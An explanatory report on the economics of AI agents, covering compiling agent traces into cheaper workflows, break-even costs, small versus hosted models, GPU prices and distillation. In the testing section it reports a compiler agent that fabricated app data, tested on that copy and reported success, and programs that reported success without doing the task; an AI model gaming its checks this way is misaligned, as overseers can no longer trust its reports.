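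Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs for tasks such as mining iron and saves the ones that work to a library. It can then combine them to do harder tasks. Voyager doesn't have to rewrite a saved program, but it still incurs the cost of using GPT-4 to decide what to do next.

### Services or agents

Eric Drexler applied a similar division of labour to AI as a whole in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He distinguishes the ability to develop new skills from the ability to do a particular job. AI systems with very general abilities could develop services on request, such as translation or engineering, each with a bounded job. Together, these services would be generally intelligent because some of them would build others, so nobody would need to build one agent that does everything. Drexler's main concern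 was safety, since people can test and limit a narrow service more easily than an agent that pursues goals over a long time.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already made the opposing case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern's economic argument is that a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a competitor whose AI acts by itself will be faster and cheaper. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because an AI that can choose its own actions can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think, and so will learn better than one that cannot. Gwern concludes that people who set out to build tools will end up building agents.

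Gwern's economic argument applies to tools that need a person at every use, but a compiled program runs without one, and faster than the agent that wrote it, so it has the advantage on repeated work. Gwern's argument about learning holds up better, because the compilers that researchers built in 2026 use an agent or a general model to write the program, and most need one again when the program stops working. Drexler also allows for this, with services that develop other services. In practice, the invoice company needs to know how often it will have to run the agent again.

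### Turning successful runs into a graph

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, measured both the cost of compiling and the saving afterwards. They used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps that checks the apps' databases after each task. The team chose three families of task:

- Follow every artist of a given genre who has at least a given number of followers.
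- Move one alarm earlier or later and turn off the others.
- Remove all songs released before or after a given year.

They compiled each family in four steps:

1. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 46 tasks across the three families, and the team saved a trace of each run, with the agent's reasoning, code and results.
2. A second agent, using the same model, received all the traces for one family and a description of the format to write in. It also got a working copy of the apps that contained only the traced tasks. Nobody told it what the task was.
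3. This agent wrote a graph of steps, ran it on the copy and compared the changes with those in the traces. It kept correcting the graph until they matched.
4. The team ran the finished graph on ten tasks per family that the second agent had not seen.

Each step in the graph is one of three types. An EXECUTE node runs code, for example to list the alarms or add 40 minutes to a time. A DECIDE node asks a model one question with a fixed set of answers, such as which of the genres in the music app the user means. A GENERATE node asks a model for something open-ended, such as an explanation to the user. The team argues that these cover every step, because a step either computes a value, picks from a list or produces something whose possible forms can't be listed.

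The software that runs the graph, not the model, controls the order of the steps. It looks up the next step and rejects any answer that is not on the list. Jev, the commercial model that picks among written options, answered the DECIDE questions.

The compiled graphs completed all 30 unseen tasks and the original agent completed 29. The median run cost $0.000023 and took 0.6 seconds with the graph, while the agent's cost $0.002276 (98 times as much) and took 46 seconds (about 76 times as long). The table applies the break-even formula to each family, counting the traces and compilation as the set-up cost.

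| Task | Model calls per run | Agent, per run | Graph, per run | Set-up cost | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 1 | $0.002247 | $0.000023 | $0.110 | 50 runs |
| Alarms | 2 | $0.001573 | $0.000034 | $0.063 | 41 runs |
| Songs | 0 | $0.004111 | $0 | $0.126 | 31 runs |

The songs graph needs no model because code can read "before 2021" directly from the request. The artists graph has to match the user's words to a genre in the app, which takes one DECIDE question.

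A company whose agent has been doing the task already has the traces, so it only has to count the compilation, which took three to five minutes. On that basis, the graphs would break even after roughly 12 to 32 further runs.

The team also changed parts of the system to see where the saving came from. When DeepSeek answered the DECIDE questions instead of Jev, each run of the graph cost seven times as much, but still a twentieth of what the agent cost. In another test, the team skipped compilation, put all the traces for a family in a prompt and had the model write a new program for every task. This also completed all 30 tasks, but it cost three times as much as the agent because the model had to reread the traces each time. So most of the saving comes from not rereading context. The agent read about 90,000 input tokens per run, and the graph read 452.

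Graphs compiled from a single trace completed all ten artist tasks but only four of the alarm tasks and two of the song tasks, because one run doesn't show which details can change. Graphs compiled from three traces completed all ten tasks in every family. Recompiling the same traces produced different graphs, with 13 to 20 nodes, but all of them passed.

The test covers new accounts, dates and data, but not new requests, since every instruction in the unseen tasks had also appeared in a trace. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that 30 successes out of 30 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 90%. They used one benchmark and one compiler, and every trace came from a successful run. Each family had at most 27 tasks, fewer than it needed to break even. The system cannot yet determine whether a new request fits an existing graph.

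### Function calls and messy invoices

Trooskens and colleagues first tested their approach on 400 function-calling questions, in which the model has to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 used 9,600 tokens to write a program and 552 tokens to answer a question directly. The program uses no tokens when it runs, so it saves tokens overall from the eighteenth use (9,600 / 552 = 17.4). At 1,000 uses, it would have used 57 times fewer tokens than answering directly, but this is a projection because the benchmark has only 400 questions.

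The programs completed 384 of the 400 tasks (96%). The other 16 programs ran without errors but gave wrong answers, which the team's accuracy check caught before deployment. Spreading the cost of the failed programs over the successful ones raises the break-even slightly, to 18.1 uses.

Comparing token counts also leaves out the difference in price between input and output. Most of the tokens used to write a program are output, which costs five times as much per token as input in the price list the team used. If all 9,600 tokens were output, they would cost 72 cents. Answering directly costs 2.15 cents each time, so the program would break even after about 33 uses.

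The team estimates that a million tasks a month would cost $555 with compiled programs and $22,000 with direct calls. But they assumed prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at a third of those prices. At the launch prices, direct calls would cost about $7,700, roughly 15 times as much as compiled programs instead of 40 times.

These break-even figures leave out staff time, which would cost far more than the tokens. Somebody has to describe the process, review the program and connect it to the company's systems. Patel and colleagues assumed that staff time costs $150 an hour. At that rate and Opus 4.5's launch price, it takes about 21,000 function calls to recover the cost of one hour of this work. On García-Carrasco and colleagues' tasks, where the agent runs on a much cheaper model, it takes about 57,000 runs. For tasks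 like those, the 45 seconds saved on each request may be worth more than the money saved.

The 5,680 invoices were harder, partly because the scans were poor. Fixed rules found only 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of currency amounts. They did better on the individual invoice lines, with 59.7%, probably because rows in a table are more regular. The program that called the model to read the fields got 80.4% of these lines right, compared with 74.5% for the model alone. So fixing the order of the steps in code seems to have improved accuracy as well as saving time.

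The median wait for an invoice was 2.7 seconds, but the average was 10.3 seconds because a tenth of the invoices needed retries, and the slowest took three minutes.

The break-even of 17 uses does not apply to invoices, because the program still calls a model for each one. Trooskens and colleagues do not give token counts for this test, so their results are not enough to calculate a new figure. The remaining call is a narrow, repetitive task of the kind that Belcak and colleagues would give to a small specialised model. The invoice company could therefore use a compiled program for the routine steps and a small model to read the fields.

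### Other compilers

Four other papers in 2026 tried compiling on different kinds of work. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to turn successful runs of data-analysis tasks into Python programs that call the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at fixed points. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) compares several runs of the same request to work out which steps depend on which. *PreAct* (Bojie Li, 2026) compiles clicks and typing into a program that checks the screen before each action. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) has a model read a web page once and write out the steps for a browser to repeat.

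| Study | Work tested | Saving when the program runs | Cost of making the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabouri and colleagues | 120 data-analysis tasks | 70 times fewer input tokens, a third of the time | no figure |
| El Yadouni and Li | one payment request, three versions | 11 calls to apps instead of 34 | no figure |
| Li, PreAct | phone, desktop and web tasks | 8.5 to 13 times faster | 1.6 to 2.2 times as long as the first run |
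| Chundru | three kinds of web job | under $0.10 instead of an estimated $150 | $0.002 to $0.092 |

Sabouri and colleagues provide the best evidence of accuracy. Their programs were right on every run, including on 108 unseen tasks, while an agent with written instructions for each task was right 97% of the time. When the team combined several requests in one prompt, the agent's accuracy fell to 23%, partly because it mixed up the instructions, but the programs still made no mistakes.

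At Haiku's list price, running a program instead of the agent saves about 2.5 cents each time, ignoring discounts for cached input. A program that cost $1 to write would pay for itself after 40 runs, but the team does not report what it cost to write the programs with Opus 5.5. Programs written from a single run failed on some new tasks. They became reliable when the model also received the template behind the requests, which shows what can vary. García-Carrasco and colleagues found the same weakness in graphs compiled from one trace.

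El Yadouni and Li compiled the task of requesting money on Venmo, a payment app, into a workflow. They used three versions of the task, each time writing the workflow from two and checking it on the third. It passed 15 of 21 checks, with perfect scores on two versions and a failure on the third, where the recipient was in the phone's contacts instead of the Venmo friend list. Neither of the runs used to write that workflow had looked in the contacts, so it stopped without requesting any money. The researchers wrote some of the rules by hand and translated the workflow into app calls themselves, so the score does not reflect the compiler alone. They claim no overall saving because they did not measure the cost of compiling.

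In an analysis of all 56 recurring scenarios in AppWorld, about half of the calls in the median scenario only looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. A compiled program could drop most of these, though some repeats may have checked that a change had worked.

Li reports that PreAct recovers its set-up time the first time a task recurs, but the measurements suggest that it takes a little longer. Compiling and checking a program took 1.62 times as long as the original run on a phone and 2.17 times as long on a desktop. Even an instant replay saves only the time of one run, so it takes at least two replays to recover the set-up time on the phone and three on the desktop.

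Chundru estimated the $150 cost of using an agent without running one. The estimate assumes that the agent visits 500 profiles, takes five steps on each and rereads a 20,000-token page at every step, which comes to 50 million tokens at $3 per million. An agent that read all five fields in one step would cost $30, and less if it used the shortened pages that Chundru gives the compiler. Chundru did measure the compiling costs, and between 80% and 94% of attempts produced a working program. But the tests used private company websites, so other researchers cannot repeat them.

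A less drastic option is to make the agent itself more efficient. Ren and Wang (2026), in *AgentPRO*, merged several model calls into one and skipped repeated reads. This cut token use by 42% on 115 AppWorld tasks that the original agent had completed, but the new agent completed only 110 of them. The saving is far smaller than a 98-fold reduction, but parts of the method work even the first time someone asks for a task.

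### Factoring on idle GPUs

A much larger example comes from cryptography. RSA encryption relies on numbers that are the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the encrypted data. In 1991, the company RSA began publishing such numbers as a challenge. The largest one factored by 2020 was 829 bits long, and factoring it took thousands of computers several months.

That record fell twice in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 using GPUs and the company's coding agent, Devin. Hall reported the next day in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but Lu had not yet explained the method. Sixteen days after Lu's record, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Claude on idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After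 RSA-260*). Weis published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. It did not find a faster way to factor numbers. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of about 1,100 GPUs. Claude also managed the jobs, but the adapted program did the factoring.

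A language model would be very inefficient at doing this arithmetic itself. Even Llama 3 8B performs about 16 billion operations to produce one token, whereas a factoring program can use all of those operations on the problem. At $2 an hour, 30 GPU-years would cost about $526,000, although these GPUs would otherwise have been idle. If Claude had used a billion output tokens, they would have cost $50,000 at GPT-6 Astra's list price, less than a tenth of the GPU cost.

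### Where compiled programs fail

A program that looks for a button labelled "Save" may stop working when the website renames the button. In Chundru's design, a program stops when it cannot find something on the page, and a model then uses the new page to repair that step. Chundru argues that websites change their structure only once or twice a year, but gives no data for this and did not test the repairs.

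Li's results on the web are a reason for caution. PreAct tests each new program by running it again and discards it if the task fails. On an online shop's administration pages, it discarded about 83% of new programs. Many of these read a value from a page that had since changed. PreAct matched a simpler system that replays recorded actions only when the agent could fall back on doing the task from scratch.

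Each repair also adds a new set-up cost. If García-Carrasco and colleagues' artists graph had to be recompiled with new traces every month, it would need to run at least 50 times a month to be worthwhile.

Unforeseen inputs are harder to deal with because the program may not stop when it meets one. Li found programs that ran to the end and reported success without doing the task. One filled in a new contact's details and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared. When PreAct kept such programs, the agent solved 1.4 fewer of 15 phone tasks on its second attempt than on its first, but when PreAct discarded them, the agent solved 1.2 more. The invoice company could have the same problem if a supplier started putting the date where the program reads the invoice number. A general model would probably detect this, but a program would need a rule that checks for it.

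Actions that can't be undone need more care. El Yadouni and Li tried to compile a request to update a Spotify playlist, but the logs did not show whether the agent had added or removed songs, so their compiler stopped without writing a program. PreAct tests a program by doing the task again, which would send a payment twice. Li suggests checking the result without repeating the action, or rehearsing it in a test environment. To rehearse, the invoice company would need a test copy of its accounting system, whereas García-Carrasco and colleagues could use AppWorld's existing test environment. Chundru has a person approve each program before it runs.

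Some decisions are also hard to write as rules. Sabouri and colleagues describe an analyst who updates a list of flats for rent every week and wants to flag likely scams. A rule can catch listings that ask for money before a viewing, but a scammer can reword the request. The program can instead call a model to judge each listing, which costs more and may give different answers on different days. Their benchmark does not test this problem, because the programs could turn every decision about the data into a rule. The team plans to build one with vaguer decisions, using people's judgements as the right answers.

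### Reading and testing a program

A company can read a program before using it, but it cannot usefully read a model's parameters. Patel and colleagues had to test their cheque model on different documents to discover that it always returned the same date. In a program, a fixed date would be visible in the code.

Trooskens and colleagues give the example of a health insurance program that decides whether to cover a diabetes drug. A model reads the doctor's notes and extracts a few facts, such as the diagnosis and the patient's body mass index. Ordinary code then applies the insurer's rules and sends implausible values, such as an impossible blood sugar reading, to a person. If a patient appeals, the insurer can find the exact line that led to the refusal. But the model could still misread the diagnosis, and a check for implausible values would not catch that error.

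A company can also test the code and the model calls separately. Sabouri and colleagues recommend standard software tests for the code. For the model calls, they suggest asking the same question many times and changing the input in ways that should not affect the answer, such as rewording a listing. They also found that planning a program can expose mistakes in the agent run it is based on. In one task, the agent compared totals instead of percentage growth but happened to get the right answer. The written instructions for the agent repeated this mistake, and its accuracy on that task fell to 67%. The model that wrote the program noticed the mistake while planning and corrected it.

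But reviewing programs takes effort, and automatic checks miss problems. Trooskens and colleagues' safety check missed 5 of 20 programs they had deliberately made insecure. Their generated programs were also harder to review because they were about three times as complex as code written by people, by a standard measure that counts the paths through the code.

Testing can go wrong too. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler rebuilt part of the music app from the traces, tested its graph on that copy and reported success, so they had to forbid it from inventing data. El Yadouni and Li's test software mistakenly ignored one of the inputs to a search, which led them to a false conclusion about their workflow. They found the error only after a round of review had missed it.

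## Whether small models stay cheap at real traffic levels

For invoices that still need a model call, Belcak and colleagues expect a small model to be far cheaper than a large one. That holds only if the company keeps its GPU busy, because it also pays for the hours when no invoices arrive. Erdil's formula for GPU time per token gives the traffic level at which the small model becomes cheaper.

### The crossover

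Suppose Llama 3 8B runs on an H100 at $2 an hour and serves one request at a time. The GPU takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, so a million tokens cost $2.65. A 70-billion-parameter model in full batches costs at least $0.079 per million tokens, about 34 times less. The small model's cost per token falls in proportion to its batch size, so it draws level at about 34 simultaneous requests. For any two dense models on the same kind of GPU, the number is

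b = b* × N_S / N_L

where N_S and N_L are the sizes of the small and the large model and b* is the best batch size, 295 on an H100. The closer the two models are in size, the more traffic the smaller one needs. A 27-billion-parameter model would need 114 simultaneous requests to match the 70-billion one. Newer GPUs raise the number too. On a GB300, whose best batch size is 469, the 8-billion-parameter model would need 54.

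That comparison understates how well the small model does, because providers do not run at the minimum cost. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B costs $0.52 per million tokens at a comfortable 69 tokens a second, and the small model needs only about five simultaneous requests to match that.

The H100 costs $48 a day. A shared 70-billion-parameter model at its minimum cost can read 1,500 tokens and write 80 for each invoice for about $0.000124, so $48 would cover 386,000 invoices a day, or nearly 12 million a month. The company with a million invoices a month would pay $1,440 for its own GPU, compared with $124 for its share of the larger model. A chatbot that writes 500-token replies to short questions would need about 1.2 million replies a day to break even on its own GPU.

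*Beyond Benchmarks* also ran its medical requests through other models on the same two GPUs, and the results show this crossover. The 32-billion-parameter WiNGPT-2.7 processed the set for $0.17, handling 128 requests at a time. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters, cost $0.34 with 8 requests at a time. At 32 simultaneous requests its cost fell to $0.15, making it cheaper than WiNGPT-2.7.

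The number of tokens a model writes affected cost even more than its size did. WiNGPT-3.0 also has 32 billion parameters, but it reasons at length before answering and wrote ten times as many tokens as WiNGPT-2.7. With 16 requests at a time, it cost $3.47 for the set, against $0.36 for WiNGPT-2.7.

### Buying the hardware

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable result for small models in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. They calculate how long a company needs to recover the price of its own GPUs by generating tokens on them instead of paying a commercial service for the same tokens. They count 54 scenarios, from nine open-weight models and six commercial services, but their published results cover five services, or 45 scenarios.

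| Open-weight models | Hardware | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 32 billion parameters | $2,000 | 0.3 to 3 months |
| 70 to 120 billion | $15,000 to $30,000 | 2.3 to 34 months |
| 235 billion to 1 trillion | $60,000 to $240,000 | 4.3 to 69 months |

In one scenario, EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, runs on a single RTX 5090 that costs $2,000. It produces 200 tokens a second through every working hour, or 126.7 million a month. That many tokens would cost $897 with GPT-5, and electricity for the card costs $15 a month, so the card pays for itself in 2.3 months.

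A small model stays cheap only if the card running it is busy all day. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and say the card pays for itself in up to three months. But 10 million tokens on GPT-5 cost only $71, so at that volume the card would take about 29 months to pay off.

The study also counts two-thirds of the tokens as output, which costs eight times as much as input on GPT-5. Output is only 5% of the tokens on the invoices, which lowers GPT-5's average price from $7.08 per million tokens to $1.69. The small model would recover some of its lost cost advantage, because a GPU processes input much faster than it generates output.

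The card also has too little memory. By the study's own figure, EXAONE's weights take up 32 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which is all the memory the card has. The company would have to compress the weights further or buy a second card to make room for the KV cache.

Pan and colleagues exclude staff time from their estimates and leave it for future work, along with checking the estimates against real deployments. At the $150 an hour that Patel and colleagues assumed, one hour of staff time a month costs ten times as much as the electricity.

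The price comparison has changed too. OpenAI is shutting GPT-5 down on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists that model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the break-even would be almost unchanged at 2.2 months. But none of the five commercial models in the study is cheap. If a 32-billion-parameter model is good enough for the job, GPT-6 Luna might be as well, and OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for it.

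At Luna's price, the 126.7 million tokens cost $46 a month. After electricity, the card saves $31 a month and takes 64 months to pay for itself. At 10 million tokens a month, it would take more than 60 years. In both cases, an hour of staff time a month would cost at least as much as the card saves. These figures use the study's $2,000 price for the card, which is probably too low in late 2026 given the shortage of memory chips.

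The company would need to test Luna's quality on its own documents, as it would EXAONE's. OpenAI does recommend Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were recently its main general models.

### Current prices

The table shows list prices per million tokens from the providers' own pages. OpenAI's prices are from November 2026, and those in Anthropic's *Pricing* are from 1 December. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the Gemini prices that apply from 1 December. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the off-peak price, from September. The table groups models by price because most of their sizes are not public.

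The invoice column assumes 1,500 input tokens and 80 output tokens, with no reasoning. The last column is the number of invoices a month at which the bill equals the rent of one H100. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts that rent at $2.82 an hour, or $2,030 a month.

| Model | Input | Output | A million invoices | Invoices a month to cover an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
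| **Large** | | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $15,200 | 134,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $7,600 | 267,000 |
| **Mid-sized** | | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3,800 | 534,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $2,850 | 712,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1,900 | 1.07 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.66 | $1.98 | $1,150 | 1.77 million |
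| **Small** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $495 | 4.1 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $190 | 10.7 million |

The most expensive models in the table cost 80 times as much as the cheapest, so whether a private small model saves money depends mostly on which of them it replaces. The company with a million invoices a month would save about $13,000 a month, before staff time, if it replaced Astra, but would lose $1,840 a month if it replaced Luna.

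An H100 is more than an 8-billion-parameter model needs. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $1.06 an hour in November 2026 for the oldest group of GPUs, or $763 a month, close to the $734 that Patel and colleagues assumed. At that price, the break-even falls to about 50,000 invoices a month against Astra and 4 million against Luna, if the older card can handle that volume. A service that has to keep running when a server breaks needs a second card, which doubles both break-even volumes.

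### Prices and costs

List prices belong in the break-even formula because they are what a customer pays. They are poor evidence of what a token costs to produce, and a company that commits to its own hardware is betting that list prices will not fall.

Providers sometimes sell at a temporary discount. Google credited back 50% of what customers spent on Gemini 4 Argon until 30 November, after which the effective price doubled. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, when its discount ends.

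Competition also affects prices. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and from customers who had become more price-conscious. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes a strategy of getting more work from each generation at a lower cost. Both explanations could be true, but such a large cut to a model already on sale suggests that the old price included a large margin.

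DeepSeek, by contrast, raised its prices. V4-Flash had cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. In August, DeepSeek (2026) introduced peak and off-peak rates, and by September the model cost $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak and twice that at peak. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists the same open-weight model at $0.09 and $0.18. A million output tokens from V4-Flash have therefore cost from $0.18 to $1.32, depending on the seller and the hour.

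DeepSeek's peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. on weekdays, Beijing time. Its customers evidently work at the same times, so even a large shared service has idle hours, which DeepSeek sells at half price.

Caching lowers the price of running agents. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input that Claude Fable 5.2 has already processed, a fortieth of the normal rate. The median coding-agent request that Quilici and colleagues recorded took 92% of its input from the cache, so it would cost about 10 cents on Fable 5.2, including the fee for storing the new part, compared with 72 cents without caching. A company that calculates its saving from uncached list prices would overestimate it sevenfold.

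DeepSeek is the only provider that has published enough to compare price with cost directly, though its figures are from early 2025. Over 24 hours, its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 227 eight-GPU servers and generated 168 billion tokens. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the hardware cost $87,072, or $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input. At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, more than six times as much. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was far lower because V3 was priced lower, much of the use was free and it gave discounts at night.

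DeepSeek ran up to 278 servers at peak and moved the spare ones to research and training at night. A company with one small model rarely has other work for its GPU.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable figures.

GPU rents have also risen for companies that run their own models. SemiAnalysis shows that contract prices for an H100 rose from $1.45–$1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Claude, growing use of open-weight models and new capital at the AI companies. Rents rose by about 40% in the months before OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%.

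### Ways to avoid idle GPUs

Supporters of small models have several answers to the problem of idle hardware, and each removes part of it.

**Sharing a base model.** A company with ten narrow tasks can train ten LoRA adapters for one base model. The GPU reads the base weights once for a batch that mixes all the tasks, then applies each request's own adapter. In Llama 3 8B, a typical rank-16 adapter for the four attention matrices in every layer has 13.6 million parameters and takes up 27 MB, or 0.17% of the model's size. A hundred of them need 2.7 GB. The extra arithmetic is similarly small.

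*S-LoRA* (Sheng and colleagues, 2023) keeps adapters in main memory and loads onto the GPU only those that the current batch needs. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, serving 2,000 adapters instead of five reduced the number of requests per second by only about 5%. A mid-sized company could therefore combine its tasks on one shared model to reach a volume that none of them has alone. This works only where an adapter is good enough, and an adapter was not good enough for Cardoso and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter document model.

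**Paying by the token for a tuned model.** Hosting services can share a base model among many customers' adapters in the same way. On global endpoints, Google charges the same per token for a tuned model as for its base model, even for a company processing only ten invoices a day. It charges 1.5 times as much on endpoints tied to a region, which a company may need to comply with data rules.

This option lasts only as long as a provider offers it. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing ones cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. A tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 for input and $3.20 for output, so processing a million invoices costs $1,456, almost eight times as much as on Luna. The tuned model will stop working on 14 January, when OpenAI retires the base model.

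If nobody is waiting for the invoices, the company can process them in overnight batches and rent a GPU for part of each night instead of the whole month. At data-sheet speeds, Llama 3 8B needs about 17 minutes for a day's 33,000 invoices. With another ten minutes a night to start the server and load the weights, the GPU costs about $38 a month at $2.82 an hour. This is the strongest objection to the crossover, because a queue of 33,000 invoices can easily supply 34 simultaneous requests.

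But the shared models are also cheaper for overnight work. Anthropic halves its prices for batch work, so processing a million invoices on Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $95. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight. The private model saves $57 a month compared with Haiku, which pays for 23 minutes of staff time. That saving disappears if the GPU reaches only a fifth of its data-sheet speed, which was about the average in Epoch AI's Kimi K2.5 runs. The company also needs to find a GPU to rent every night, which would have been difficult in the spring of 2026.

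If staff already have computers with suitable graphics cards, a company can run a small model on them at no extra hardware cost. Idle hours then don't matter, but the company still pays for electricity. By Pan and colleagues' figures, an RTX 5090 that produces 200 tokens a second uses $0.12 of electricity per million tokens. One person can't fill a batch, and at 50 tokens a second the electricity would cost $0.48 per million tokens, about the same as Luna's price for output. This saves little or nothing against the cheapest hosted models, so a company would choose it for privacy or offline use.

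### When each side is right

If only a model like Astra or Fable can do the job without training, and a tuned small model can match it, the small model is cheaper at quite ordinary volumes. With the H100's rent and Patel and colleagues' $1,000 a month for maintenance, it breaks even with Astra at about 200,000 invoices a month, plus the extra volume needed to recover the set-up cost. Below that, the company would do better with a provider that charges by the token to host tuned models.

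If Luna or Haiku can already do the job, the same sum gives about 16 million invoices a month, which very few companies have. In this case the supporters of a shared model are right, as long as that model is small.

The mixed cases depend on how much work can wait. A company that needs answers within a second has to keep a GPU running through quiet periods, and its cost depends on how many requests arrive at once. At data-sheet speeds, an H100 running Llama 3 8B has to be busy for about an eighth of the month to beat Luna's standard price, and a quarter of the month to beat a half-price batch rate. At half those speeds, it has to be busy for twice as long.

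A company can settle most of this with its own records. It needs to know how many requests overlap in each minute of a normal month, how many tokens are in each request, and how the cheapest hosted models score on a few hundred of its own documents. The most useful evidence for the wider dispute would be bills from companies that run their own models, along with the GPU-hours they paid for and the tokens they processed. Providers could supply the rest by publishing their average batch sizes and the share of GPU time they sell, as DeepSeek partly did in 2025.

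## How distillation teaches a small model one task

In distillation, the student can learn a task from the teacher's probabilities, answers or reasoning, or from the teacher's scores for what the student writes. The choice affects the result and the cost.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose an invoice shows a total with no currency sign, and the next token has to name the currency. For simplicity, suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives EUR 70%, USD 25% and GBP 5%. Before training, the student gives them 40%, 20% and 40%.

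In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained small networks to copy all of a larger network's probabilities instead of only its top answer. The low probabilities help because they show which wrong answers are nearly right. For example, a small network identifying a currency can learn that USD is a more plausible answer than GBP.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from the teacher. The usual one here is the KL divergence,

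loss = Σ q × ln(q / p)

where q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. In the example, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40), or 0.34. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Hinton and colleagues also softened the probabilities of both networks, so that the unlikely answers counted for more. They raised each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 70%, 25% and 5% become 54%, 32% and 14%.

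This method needs a lot of data from the teacher. A Qwen model's vocabulary has about 150,000 entries, so a single text of 1,000 tokens produces about 150 million probabilities (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2026, *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*). Developers therefore usually keep only the few most likely at each position. They also need access to the teacher's probabilities, which commercial APIs rarely provide in full. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, and models from different developers usually don't.

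A developer can reuse the teacher's probabilities for several students. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three small general models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that learned from one set of probabilities produced by an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Training all three took less than 12% of the computation used to train the teacher. But each student still trained on 1.7 trillion tokens because it was learning language from scratch, a step that a company can skip by fine-tuning an existing model.

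### Training on the teacher's text

A company that can reach the teacher only through an API can have it write answers and fine-tune the student on them. For each token that the teacher wrote, the loss is

loss = −ln p

If the teacher wrote EUR, the loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Training on this example raises the student's probability for EUR and lowers it for the other two, including USD, which the teacher gave a 25% probability. Over many similar invoices, the teacher would write USD that often, and the student's probability for USD would gradually approach 25%. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), training on sampled text therefore gives the same result on average as matching the probabilities, though the student learns less from each token.

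The teacher has to be good enough to write reliable examples. According to *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book's course on training language models, models first met this standard with GPT-4's class, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were too unreliable to generate or check training data.

The teacher can also write out its reasoning before each answer, and the student can train on both with the same loss. If an invoice shows a subtotal and a tax rate but no total, a student trained only on the answer has to learn to produce the total in one step, whereas the reasoning includes the steps of calculating the tax and adding it to the subtotal.

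Training texts are much longer when they include reasoning. *On-Policy Distillation* cites two models that were trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5%, and the one with 14 billion scored 69.7%.

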